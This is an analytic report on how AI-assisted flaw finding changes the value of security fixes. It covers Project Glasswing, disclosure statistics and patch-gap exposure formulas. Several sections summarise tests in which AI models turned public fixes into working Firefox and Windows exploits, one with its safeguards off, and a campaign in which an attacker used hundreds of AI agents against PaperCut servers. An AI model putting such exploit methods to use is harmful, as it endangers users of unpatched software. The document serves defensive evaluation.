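Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that several groups can now use AI to find the same flaw independently and cheaply. Ablon and Bogart had already written in 2017 that researchers using the same search techniques could often find the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. If attackers and defenders run similar models, *r* should rise, so each fix would prevent more harm.

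If defenders have a much better model than attackers, many of the extra flaws that defenders find will be ones attackers couldn't have found, at least for now. The table shows how this changes the invented example, where *e* is 20%, damage is $5 million and 70% of users install the fix.

| Situation | *r* | *s* | Prevented | Caused | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 2% | $70,000 | $30,000 | +$40,000 |
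| Fixes reveal more | 10% | 5% | $70,000 | $75,000 | −$5,000 |
| Both sides use similar models | 50% | 5% | $350,000 | $75,000 | +$275,000 |
| Similar models, and fixes reveal much more | 50% | 20% | $350,000 | $300,000 | +$50,000 |
| Only defenders have a strong model | 2% | 5% | $14,000 | $75,000 | −$61,000 |

The last row would be misleading over a longer period. Half of the old OpenBSD flaws that were found had survived at least 2.6 years, and attackers may get a comparable model much sooner. A flaw with a 2% chance of rediscovery this year might have a 50% chance over three years. Estimators therefore have to choose a period before they choose *r*, and use the same period for the estimate of misuse harm.

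AI probably also raises *e*. The private group in the RAND study took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and Mosk describes a model that delivers the exploit along with its report of the flaw. But an attacker needs only one way into a network, so if AI finds a hundred, the chance that the attacker uses any particular one may fall.

The damage *D* depends more on where the software runs than on how someone found the flaw, though it would rise if AI helped intruders do more once inside. AI can shorten the wait for a fix by helping to write and test it, but users still have to install it. Attackers can also use AI to work out a flaw from its fix, which raises *s*.

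### Whether a program can run out of flaws

The formula assumes that an attacker who loses one flaw gives up. If there is a 60% chance that the attacker has another that works just as well, the fix in the original example prevents $28,000 of harm instead of $70,000. The $30,000 of harm that the fix causes may not shrink as much, because a published fix also reaches attackers who had no other way in. The fix could then do slightly more harm than good. The value of fixing a flaw therefore depends partly on how many other flaws remain.

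Security specialists have long disagreed about how common software flaws are. Ablon and Bogart recount that in 2014 Bruce Schneier thought flaws were plentiful, while Dan Geer thought they were scarce enough for the US government to corner the market in them. The low rediscovery rate that Ablon and Bogart found fits either view, since two people seldom find the same flaw if there are very many or if each is very hard to find.

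The OpenBSD result is evidence that a program can become safer as developers remove its old flaws. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the study to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and found that both had become less vulnerable, although newer code wasn't necessarily more secure. Other software doesn't always follow this pattern. *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine XRDS, found that security bugs neither rose nor fell consistently across many projects, although some individual projects had strong trends.

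Fewer reports can also mean that fewer people are looking for flaws. Ozment and Schechter couldn't adjust for effort or skill, because reports don't include that information. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found in *Software Security Economics* that the number of people contributing fixes to Mozilla's software changed in proportion to the number of fixes. This makes it hard to tell whether a drop in fixes means that fewer flaws remain or that fewer people are working on them.

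The 2026 evidence counts against the idea that well-tested programs had few flaws left. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release. Disclosures also jumped at the firms in Project Glasswing, the early-access programme Mosk studied. The earlier decline in Firefox may have occurred because existing methods were running out of flaws they could find, while many others remained. But defenders would also produce a large batch of fixes if they were beginning to use up the supply of remaining flaws. Mosk observes only disclosed flaws, so we can't tell from the jump how many are left.

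Repairing a flaw prevents harm only if attackers could otherwise find it. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and the best model available to attackers can find 60 of them. If defenders fix those 60, attackers using that model won't find any of the remaining 940. A better model might find another 100, which defenders would have to find and fix before attackers got that model.

Defenders could test for this by running the same model, with the same budget, on a program after each round of fixes, with no other changes to the code. If the model found fewer flaws each time, the flaws it could find would be running out. In software still under development, new code would replace some of the fixed flaws with new ones. In the OpenBSD study, 53 of the 140 flaws came from code that developers added or changed after the study began.

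## What happened when defenders got a strong model first: Project Glasswing

The previous section described an invented case in which only defenders had a strong model. Something close to this happened in 2026, when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. The project gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work, while the public had only weaker models. Public records of software flaws cover the months before and after, so researchers can check what the early access changed.

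### Who had the model

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists twelve partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other unnamed organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined, and on 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members included suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

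Everyone outside Glasswing still had weaker AI models. Mosk cites ExploitBench, a test that scores how many attack goals a model reaches when it tries to turn flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was then available to the public, and 21.4 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Glasswing can therefore show what defenders gain from one strong model when both sides already have weaker ones, which is closer to what a company needs to know when deciding about a release. It can't show what defenders gain from AI compared with having none.

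### Comparing firms with and without access

Mosk compared the number of flaws published each month in each firm's products, regardless of who found them, for 13 firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM) and 267 Chinese firms. The comparison covered the six months before the launch and the six months after it, from October 2025 to September 2026. None of the 267 could join the project, because Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese majority ownership from all its models since September 2025.

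Mosk used difference-in-differences, which removes the change in the group without access from the change in the group with it. This avoids crediting Mythos Preview with the effects of other things that changed that spring, such as better public AI tools. The average Glasswing firm went from 29 published flaws a month to about 116, nearly four times as many. The Chinese firms, which didn't have access, together went from 157 to 193, a rise of 23%. Dividing the nearly fourfold increase by 1.23 leaves a factor of about 3.2.

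Mosk's main estimate is lower. It averages the proportional changes of individual firms, so a firm with few flaws counts as much as Microsoft. By this measure, access raised disclosures by about 120%, or 36 extra flaws per firm per month. A second method, which gives more weight to firms with many flaws, gives an increase of about threefold.

Both figures assume that without Glasswing the two groups would have grown at the same rate. Nobody can observe that, but Mosk ran several checks. The groups had not diverged significantly before the partners got the model, and repeating the analysis with a false launch date one year earlier showed no effect. When any single Glasswing firm was left out, the estimated increase stayed between about 100% and 140%.

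### What the extra flaws were

Mosk found little sign that firms had doubled their counts by publishing trivial flaws or clearing out old reports. High-impact flaws, rated above the median for the damage they allow, rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, an increase of 23 per firm per month. Flaws that an attacker can use over a network without a password roughly doubled. The increase also went beyond memory errors, which AI finds easily because a crash confirms them. Missing permission checks and similar mistakes, which no automatic test can confirm, rose by a similar proportion.

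Firms reserve an identifying number for a flaw when they accept or confirm it. The median time from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months didn't change.

At the average firm, the number of flaws credited to its own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32. This is the most direct evidence that the model helped, but it accounts for only a third of the total rise. Reports from outsiders tripled, from 18 a month to 54, and flaws with no named finder rose from 7 to 30. Some of the outsiders worked for other Glasswing partners, but many were individuals with no access to the model. Better public tools, or more interest in these firms' products, may explain part of the increase.

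One of those public tools was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and which Chinese firms couldn't use either. When Mosk allowed for Opus 4.6, the rise attributed to Mythos Preview fell from 120% to about 63%. The split is rough because the calculation assigns March to Opus, although the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview that month.

Mozilla's work on Firefox allows a more direct comparison of the two models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 using Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla is not among the 13 firms, and it may have searched harder the second time, but a tenfold difference between releases so close together is hard to explain by effort alone.

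### Fixing, and the outside researchers

Finding more flaws could have only lengthened the queue for repairs. Mosk checked this using records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports to software makers and logs the dates of report and fix. Glasswing firms fixed these flaws no more slowly than before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The teams that package Linux for users also kept up, with a median of one day from a flaw's publication to its fix.

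These records include only flaws that someone eventually fixed and published, so a growing backlog of unfixed flaws wouldn't appear in them. There probably was one, since Anthropic reported that by late May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity and hadn't yet disclosed most of them. By comparison, the extra disclosures at the 13 firms come to about 470 a month.

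Outside researchers, who are often paid for each valid report, now had to compete with company staff using a better model. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers without that exposure, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were just as likely to stay active. The numbers per person are small. Among the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, the drop was about one flaw every two years. Part of the drop may also continue an earlier trend.

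If the shift is real, some of the defensive benefit reaches firms that never had the model, and an estimate based only on the partners would miss it.

### What attackers did

Mosk used two public catalogues of exploited flaws to date attacks. Relative to Chinese firms, the share of Glasswing firms' flaws exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. The share fell by about two thirds, which is not the same as two thirds fewer attacks.

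However, the number of exploited flaws didn't fall measurably. For this count, Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms with 26 other large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of the Glasswing firms' flaws per month within three months of publication, both before and after the launch.

The share of published flaws that attackers use can fall simply because firms publish more flaws. Before the launch, these firms published about 342 flaws a month, and attackers used 6.5 of them, or 1.9%. If the firms published two thirds more and attackers still used 6.5, the share would drop to 1.1%, but victims would be no better off.

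An unchanged number also doesn't prove that the fixes achieved nothing. The count is small, and Mosk's standard errors imply a 95% range from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. That range is consistent with either a real improvement or a moderate deterioration.

The fall in the share was concentrated in zero-days, flaws that attackers were already using when they became public. The probability that a published flaw was a zero-day fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Early discovery ought to prevent this kind of attack, which matters more than most because the victims have no fix to install.

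But here, too, only the zero-day share fell. The Glasswing firms had about four zero-days a month, and that number didn't change significantly. Mosk points out that when firms find thousands more flaws by scanning, the share falls almost automatically, even if attackers lose nothing. This is because many zero-days become public when someone notices an attack, which isn't how scans find flaws.

A fall in the *number* of zero-days would be evidence that defenders were finding vulnerabilities before attackers. Mosk expects any fall to come late, because before the launch attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. At four zero-days a month, even a large drop would be hard to detect in half a year.

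Attacks that begin after publication help estimate a different term, the chance that a fix shows attackers where a flaw was. Mosk found no significant rise in these attacks, which is mildly reassuring, but the 95% range runs from a fall of nearly 80% to almost a tripling, so the chance could be considerably higher than this result suggests. Public code for exploiting the firms' flaws increased by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. The extra flaws also scored as high as earlier ones on a standard forecast of which flaws attackers will use. Attackers apparently had more flaws to choose from but didn't attack more, perhaps because they lacked the capacity.

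Multiplying the extra disclosures by the old exploitation share of 1.9% overstates the harm prevented. An extra 36 flaws per firm each month at 13 firms comes to about 2,800 in six months, which would mean 53 exploited flaws prevented. But at the usual rate, attackers would have exploited only about 39 of these firms' new flaws in that time, and Mosk found no clear reduction. The old share is too high for flaws found by scanning because it includes flaws that became public only because attackers were using them. Any harm the 2,800 fixes prevent would probably have come mostly in later years, when attackers might have found the same flaws themselves.

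### The weaker comparison and the missing installation data

Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison group. Even the 27 largest and best known publish about five flaws a month each, compared with 29 for a Glasswing firm. Chinese law also requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they may tell foreigners. Mosk found no sign that disclosure in China changed around the launch.

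Attacks are harder to compare. The first evidence that attackers have used a flaw appears a median of 175 days after publication for Chinese products and zero days for Glasswing firms' products. Only eight flaws in Chinese products in the study period had been exploited within three months, compared with 59 in Glasswing firms' products. The two-thirds fall in the exploited share therefore depends on very few Chinese cases, and Mosk calls it suggestive but not established.

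The 26 non-Chinese firms, which include Oracle, Intel and several banks, are more similar to the partners. When the partners are compared with these firms, access raised disclosures by only about 40%, a result significant only at the 10% level by the study's usual test. This comparison covers just two months because it has to stop in May, before the expansion. Much of the increase came later. Microsoft averaged 100 published flaws a month before the launch, 178 in April and May, and 592 from June to September.

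Some of the 26 may also have had the model already. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, is one of the 26, but Anthropic's May update cites its discovery of 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical in severity, as an example of what partners had achieved. Including such firms in the comparison group makes the effect look smaller than it was. In Mosk's data, Cloudflare published no flaws in April or May, probably because a company can fix bugs in a service it runs itself without telling anyone. Counts of published flaws leave out those fixes.

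Mosk observes when a firm releases a fix but not whether anyone installs it, so *c* in the formula for the value of one fix remains unknown. This is the study's most serious limit for estimating prevented harm. The study also doesn't measure financial damage, so it can't be used to calculate a defensive credit in dollars. It is good evidence that a strong model helps large firms find serious flaws, but much weaker evidence about how many attacks this has prevented.

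### Counts from other code and other stages

Other published counts range from a few hundred flaws to more than a hundred thousand, largely because they cover different things.

The largest figure comes from the partners, who found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, while Anthropic's scanning of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated high or critical. The figures come from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check this, since much of the code is private.

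| Source | Whose code | Stage | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's partner survey, April–July | Glasswing partners that answered | Verified | at least 129,000 |
| Mosk, April–September | 13 firms | Published, whoever found them | about 9,000 |
| Mozilla | Firefox 150 | Fixed | 271 |
| Anthropic's dashboard, to 2 November | Open-source projects | Possible flaws, mostly unchecked | 37,966 |
| The same dashboard | Open-source projects | Fix released | 629 |

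The last two rows come from the part of the work that outsiders can follow. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software and a ledger of individual findings. Volunteers maintain many of the projects, and they receive Anthropic's reports whether or not they have their own AI.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is the harshest assessment of these records. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and keeps one of the attack catalogues that Mosk used. Its researcher Patrick Garrity analysed the ledger as it stood on 2 November.

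| Ledger on 2 November 2026 | Count | Share of all 37,966 | Share of the 5,276 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 | 19.4% | |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries | 5,276 | 13.9% | 100% |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 | 12.8% | 92.2% |
| Not yet reported | 193 | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Marked fixed | 217 | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The percentages here are recalculated from the counts because some of those in the press are wrong. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, says the 4,866 reported flaws are almost 13% of the 5,276, but they are 92% of the 5,276 and 13% of the full 37,966. The 217 fixes are slightly more than 0.5% of the 37,966, not less.

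The 5,276 are what rem一ains after subtracting 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries, so Poireault is too generous in describing them as validated. By then Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them without an independent check, and those may include false alarms.

The figure of 217 fixes, on the other hand, is too low. Anthropic counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis that compared the two sets of numbers, explains that the 217 are only the entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. The gap between the two counts has grown since September, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. By November the dashboard figure had risen by 208 and the ledger figure by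 only 15. VulnCheck presents the 15 as evidence that repairs have stalled, but most of the new repairs are not marked "fixed" in the ledger.

Even 629 is only 12% of the flaws reported. But more than half of the reports entered the ledger after the September analysis, so many maintainers may have had only weeks to respond.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck treats the sudden increase in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first while Anthropic's reports wait, but the count doesn't measure rediscovery. In September, Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence of it.

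VulnCheck also traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them, or 0.45%. Garrity sees this as a reason to doubt that the flaws were dangerous. It may be, but successful defence would also produce a low rate, because attackers can't do much with a flaw that users have already patched. To tell these explanations apart, we would have to know what attackers would have found without Anthropic's reports.

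### Waiting for human review

Anthropic says few flaws have been fixed because people can't check and repair them as fast as the models find them. It calls human review the "rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed many more flaws than it has had the capacity to report. By November, external security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 findings (about 17%) and judged 94.2% of the ones they reviewed to be real.

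The next delay is waiting for maintainers to patch the flaws. In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning product for businesses, customers used a weaker public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

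On 8 October Anthropic began offering a scanner that maintainers could request for their own projects, leaving them to check the results. By then, Poireault notes, it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for all of its findings. This shifts the checking from Anthropic, which is short of reviewers, to maintainers, who may have even less time.

Curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, shows what that work can involve. In May its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos Preview. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. After hours of checking, only one low-severity flaw remained, according to KIberblick. By November Anthropic had sent curl 45 reports. Of the 34 that curl had published, six described low-severity vulnerabilities, 19 described none and nine were still waiting for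 a verdict, according to VulnCheck.

Of the 25 curl reports with a verdict, 24% were real, compared with Anthropic's 94.2%. The two rates measure different things, because Anthropic's covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed and counts a bug as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't think it worth fixing. Curl is also just one project, but maintainers elsewhere have judged the flaws less serious than the model did. Garrity found that, among findings both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Using the model's severity ratings to value the fixes will therefore overstate the credit.

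Checking findings more carefully before reporting them seems to help. KIberblick runs a small AI scanning service that verifies every finding first, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. That method is slow, and nobody has shown that it would work for tens of thousands of findings.

The formula for the value of a fix leaves out the time lost to false alarms in AI-assisted defence. This lost time can also change how a project handles real flaws. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Attackers can read those posts before curl has released a fix.

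## The race between a fix and an attack

Mosk could see when a firm released a fix but not when its customers installed it. The formula for the value of one fix also leaves out this timing, because it uses a single figure for the share of users who install the fix. But a fix that 90% of users install within a week prevents more harm than one that takes three months to reach the same share.

### The steps on each side

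An attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit for it, find systems that run the software, and break in. A defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it, ship it, and wait for users to install it. Even when a defender finds the flaw first, publishing the fix helps attackers find it too, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see which code changed. The time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it is called the *patch gap*.

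Comparing versions used to be slow work for specialists, which gave users time to update. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 publicly known flaws took a month or more to exploit.

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much of this time AI removes. They gave Claude models 18 published fixes for the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the fixed flaws in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. Mozilla had taken a median of 19 days to release these fixes after adding them to its public code. Mythos Preview also built eight exploits for a set of 21 Windows flaws, without source code, for about $2,000 each. The best public model, with its safeguards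 off, built two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows. The Firefox exploits were not complete attacks, because they worked against one component without the rest of the browser's protections.

AI also speeds up the defenders' early steps. Anthropic describes "patching agents" that write a fix and check that it works. Installation is probably the step AI speeds up least, because much of the delay has nothing to do with writing code. Even Windows Autopatch, a fairly fast update service for business computers, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of devices and forces a restart only on day 11, according to Xiao and colleagues. Factories are slower because industrial updates need extensive testing, have to wait for scheduled maintenance and can interrupt production, according to US government guidance cited in *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region*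 (Moody's, 2026). Large companies surveyed by the software supplier Chainguard also struggled with disruption to their operations, as well as competing business priorities, according to *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched* (Poireault, 2026).

### How much exposure a faster exploit adds

In an invented example, users install a fix at an even rate until all of them have it after *T* days. On day *t*, the share of users still unprotected is 1 − *t*/*T*. If attackers have a working exploit on day *e*, total exposure is the unprotected share added up from day *e* to day *T*:

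$$\text{exposure} = \int_e^T \left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)dt = \frac{(T-e)^2}{2T}$$

On a graph, this is the area of a triangle with base *T* − *e* and height (*T* − *e*)/*T*. The unit is one day with every user exposed, so two days with half of them exposed also count as one unit. Qualys uses a similar measure in *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, multiplying the number of vulnerable machines by the days they stay exposed.

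Suppose users install a fix at a steady rate over 90 days. An exploit ready on day 40 leaves exposure of 50²/180, equivalent to 13.9 days with every system unpatched. If AI lets attackers finish on day 4, exposure rises to 86²/180, or 41.1 days, about three times as much, even though users install the fix as quickly as before.

To get back to 13.9 days when the exploit is ready on day 4, defenders need a *T* that satisfies:

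$$\frac{(T-4)^2}{2T} = 13.9$$

The answer is about 35 days, so installation has to finish in roughly two fifths of the time it used to take.

Attackers can gain little by speeding up further. An exploit that is ready the moment the fix appears leaves 45 days of exposure, only four more than one ready on day 4. Almost any further change in exposure has to come from how quickly defenders install the fix.

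Now suppose attackers get AI in the first year, but defenders don't make full use of it until the third. The number of flaws and the rate of attack stay the same throughout.

| | Exploit ready | Installation complete | Exposure per flaw | Change from before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | day 40 | day 90 | 13.9 days | |
| First year | day 4 | day 90 | 41.1 days | +27.2 |
| Second year | day 4 | day 35 | 13.7 days | −0.2 |
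| Third year and after | day 4 | day 20 | 6.4 days | −7.5 |

AI adds a lot of exposure in the first year but removes some in the third. The cumulative change in exposure stays positive for five years and turns negative in the sixth. These results all describe the same technology, so a net figure means little unless the estimator gives the date or period it covers.

### Fixes that have not shipped yet

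In the example, users can install the fix as soon as it is visible. With open-source software they often can't, because developers add a fix to the public code before they release the new version. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested what attackers could do in that interval in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. The research institute Epoch AI ran the test with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August.

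The model got a version of Firefox, simple tools and only the information that was public on the day that version came out. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer. No provider's safeguards stopped it, and it succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

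Repeating the experiment from scratch would have cost more than $1,000. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. To attack the newest versions, the model needed a separate, unpublished flaw as well as the fix. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that the model found this flaw again in every attempt. Mozilla repaired it on 27 October, which should make such attacks harder. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of spending, though Ament and colleagues don't take that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe.

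The test is good evidence that *s* in the earlier formula, the chance that someone learns of a flaw through its fix and exploits it, has risen for browsers. It doesn't give a value for *s*, because it measured whether a model could build the exploit, not whether criminals do. Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence.

The exposure formula needs another term for this case. If the fix is visible on day 0 but ships only on day *L*, and the exploit is ready before then, all users are exposed until the release:

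$$\text{exposure} = (L - e) + \frac{T}{2}$$

Here *T* counts from the release. With the 19-day wait that Xiao and colleagues measured and an exploit ready on day 2, the first term is 17 days. A one-week wait would reduce it to 5 days. To save the same 12 days through faster installation, Mozilla would have to cut *T* by 24 days, because each day cut from *T* saves only half a day of exposure. Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week. Developers can also keep a fix out of the public code until they are ready to release it, which Ament and colleagues recommend. But they expect this to help less as models get better at reading programs without source code, which Mythos Preview did with Windows.

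### When attacks start before the fix

PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, had two critical flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Its developers released fixes on 21 October 2026, but *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Amazon traced an attempt to exploit the flaws back to 17 October. In the formula, *e* is therefore −4. Everyone is exposed for the four days before the fix appears, and exposure is 4 + *T*/2.

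Attackers may not have found the flaws on their own, since Tsai quotes talk at the time that the exploits had leaked. Even a vague leak can now be enough to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer who knew roughly what another flaw was about and used AI agents to find it well before the public fix. If attackers learned of the PHP flaws from people preparing the fix, the harm done in those four days should be subtracted from the harm that the defence is credited with preventing.

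*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attack activity grew soon after the release and that many servers were still running outdated versions. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes a calmer situation in late October. The two accounts are compatible if most of the activity was scanning and failed attempts. Administrators had reacted quickly, and *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide. Some websites went offline until they had the fix.

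In December, Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted to these and other flaws discovered with AI. The small number of known break-ins can't settle this, because it could result from fast patching or from flaws that were hard to exploit in practice. An estimator who credits the patching with preventing a disaster should also subtract the harm caused by taking websites offline.

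The PHP case also shows why it is risky to count the benefit from the day someone finds a flaw. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small group of PHP's maintainers had known about the bug for two years, but that knowledge protected no one until the fix came out. About a month later, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026), a new flaw reopened the same route of attack, so administrators had another update to install.

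### When AI also runs the attack

Xiao and colleagues note that attackers also need time to find targets, reach them and avoid detection, so developing an exploit faster need not make an attack much faster. A campaign against PaperCut, software that organisations use to manage their printers, is evidence that AI can shorten these steps too. *Agents Gone Wild*, by GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks through its own network of sensors, describes how, on 31 August 2026, an attacker used AI to develop and test exploits for two PaperCut flaws, then used hundreds of AI agents against real systems. GreyNoise counted 440 compromised servers in 48 countries. Eleven organisations were compromised within 26 seconds. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the servers belonged to 395 organisations.

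The PaperCut attack may not have been a patch-gap attack. Ahmed (2026), in *Hackers Use Hundreds of AI Agents to Exploit PaperCut Zero-Days*, calls both flaws zero-days. If that is right, the victims had no fix to install, and the attack should count towards gross misuse risk but not as an example of a fix leading attackers to a flaw.

Speed like this still matters for the patch gap because it changes what an estimator should measure. Adding up days of exposure makes sense when attackers work through their targets slowly, since a system that stays open twice as long is about twice as likely to be attacked. If attackers can reach every exposed system in a day, the harm depends on the share of users who are unprotected when the exploit is ready, which is 1 − *e*/*T*. In the example, that share is 56% if the exploit is ready on day 40 and 96% if it is ready on day 4. Installation would have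 to finish in 9 days instead of 35 to bring the share back to 56%.

This matters even if no attacker reaches everyone. But few attackers have yet run hundreds of agents at once, and *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Moody's thinks high computing costs still limit the use of frontier models in large campaigns. For most attacks, the right target for installing the fix in this example is probably between 9 and 35 days.

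### Measured times to exploit and to patch

Published figures for *e* disagree because researchers measure from different starting points and include different flaws. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, which draws on break-ins that the company's Mandiant staff investigated, puts the average time to exploit a flaw at −7 days in 2025, meaning a week before the fix. In the same series, the average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and −1 in 2024, according to Qualys. The security firm Flashpoint, which Moody's cites, measures from public disclosure to the first observed attack and found an average of 44 days in 2025, down from 115 in 2024.

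| Figure | What it measures | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Average time from fix to first attack | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |
| Flashpoint | Average time from disclosure to first observed attack | 115 days (2024) | 44 days (2025) |
| Moody's | Median time an exploited flaw stays visible from the internet | | 87 days |
| Verizon | Typical time to repair exploited flaws fully | 32 days | 43 days |

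The average of −7 days doesn't show how long attackers typically need to study a fix, because zero-days enter it as negative numbers, and a few flaws that attackers used for months in secret can outweigh many that they exploited after the fix. An estimator who wants *e* for the patch gap should take the zero-days out and treat them separately. The Flashpoint figure is closer to what the formula needs, though it too covers only flaws that attackers eventually used. Both series end in 2025, before the release of any of the models that built exploits in the Firefox tests.

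Moody's estimated how long organisations take to install fixes from internet scans of about 9,500 organisations whose credit it rates. Half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using no longer appeared in the scans after 87 days. The median was 59 days for flaws that ransomware gangs used and 107 days for flaws with no known attacks. The data date from February, as Poireault explains, although some press coverage presented the 87-day figure as new when Moody's repeated it in a report on 19 October 2026. Moody's warned that patching times may have changed since February. The count starts when a scan first detects the flaw on an organisation's network, which may not be the day the fix came out.

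Verizon's yearly report on data breaches gives a shorter time, which rose from 32 days to 43 in the 2026 edition. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* calls this figure a median, and the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* calls it a mean. Over the same period, the typical organisation had about 50% more critical flaws to deal with. The extra work may have caused the delay, although the figures alone can't prove it. If it did, finding more flaws with AI also lengthens *T* for each of them. In the example, lengthening installation by the same third, from 90 days to 121, would raise exposure from 41 days to 57 when the exploit is ready on day 4.

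The assumption that users install at an even rate also affects the answer. Many organisations update soon and some take more than a year. Suppose instead that a constant percentage of the remaining users install each day, and that half have done so after *m* days. Exposure is then:

$$\text{exposure} = \frac{m}{\ln 2} \times 2^{-e/m}$$

With *m* at 87 days, an exploit ready on day 44 leaves 88 days of exposure, and one ready on day 4 leaves 122. Users who update late make both figures much higher than in the first example, but the faster exploit now adds only 38% instead of tripling the total. Cutting the median from 87 days to 64 would offset that increase. These inputs come from different studies of different flaws, so the result is only an illustration. An estimator needs the whole installation curve, because the median alone doesn't determine how many users are still exposed after a year.

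### Safer software later, or a lasting disadvantage

A program's total exposure each year is the number of its exploitable flaws multiplied by the exposure per flaw. Optimists about the long run mostly expect the number of flaws to fall, while pessimists mostly doubt that the exposure per flaw will fall.

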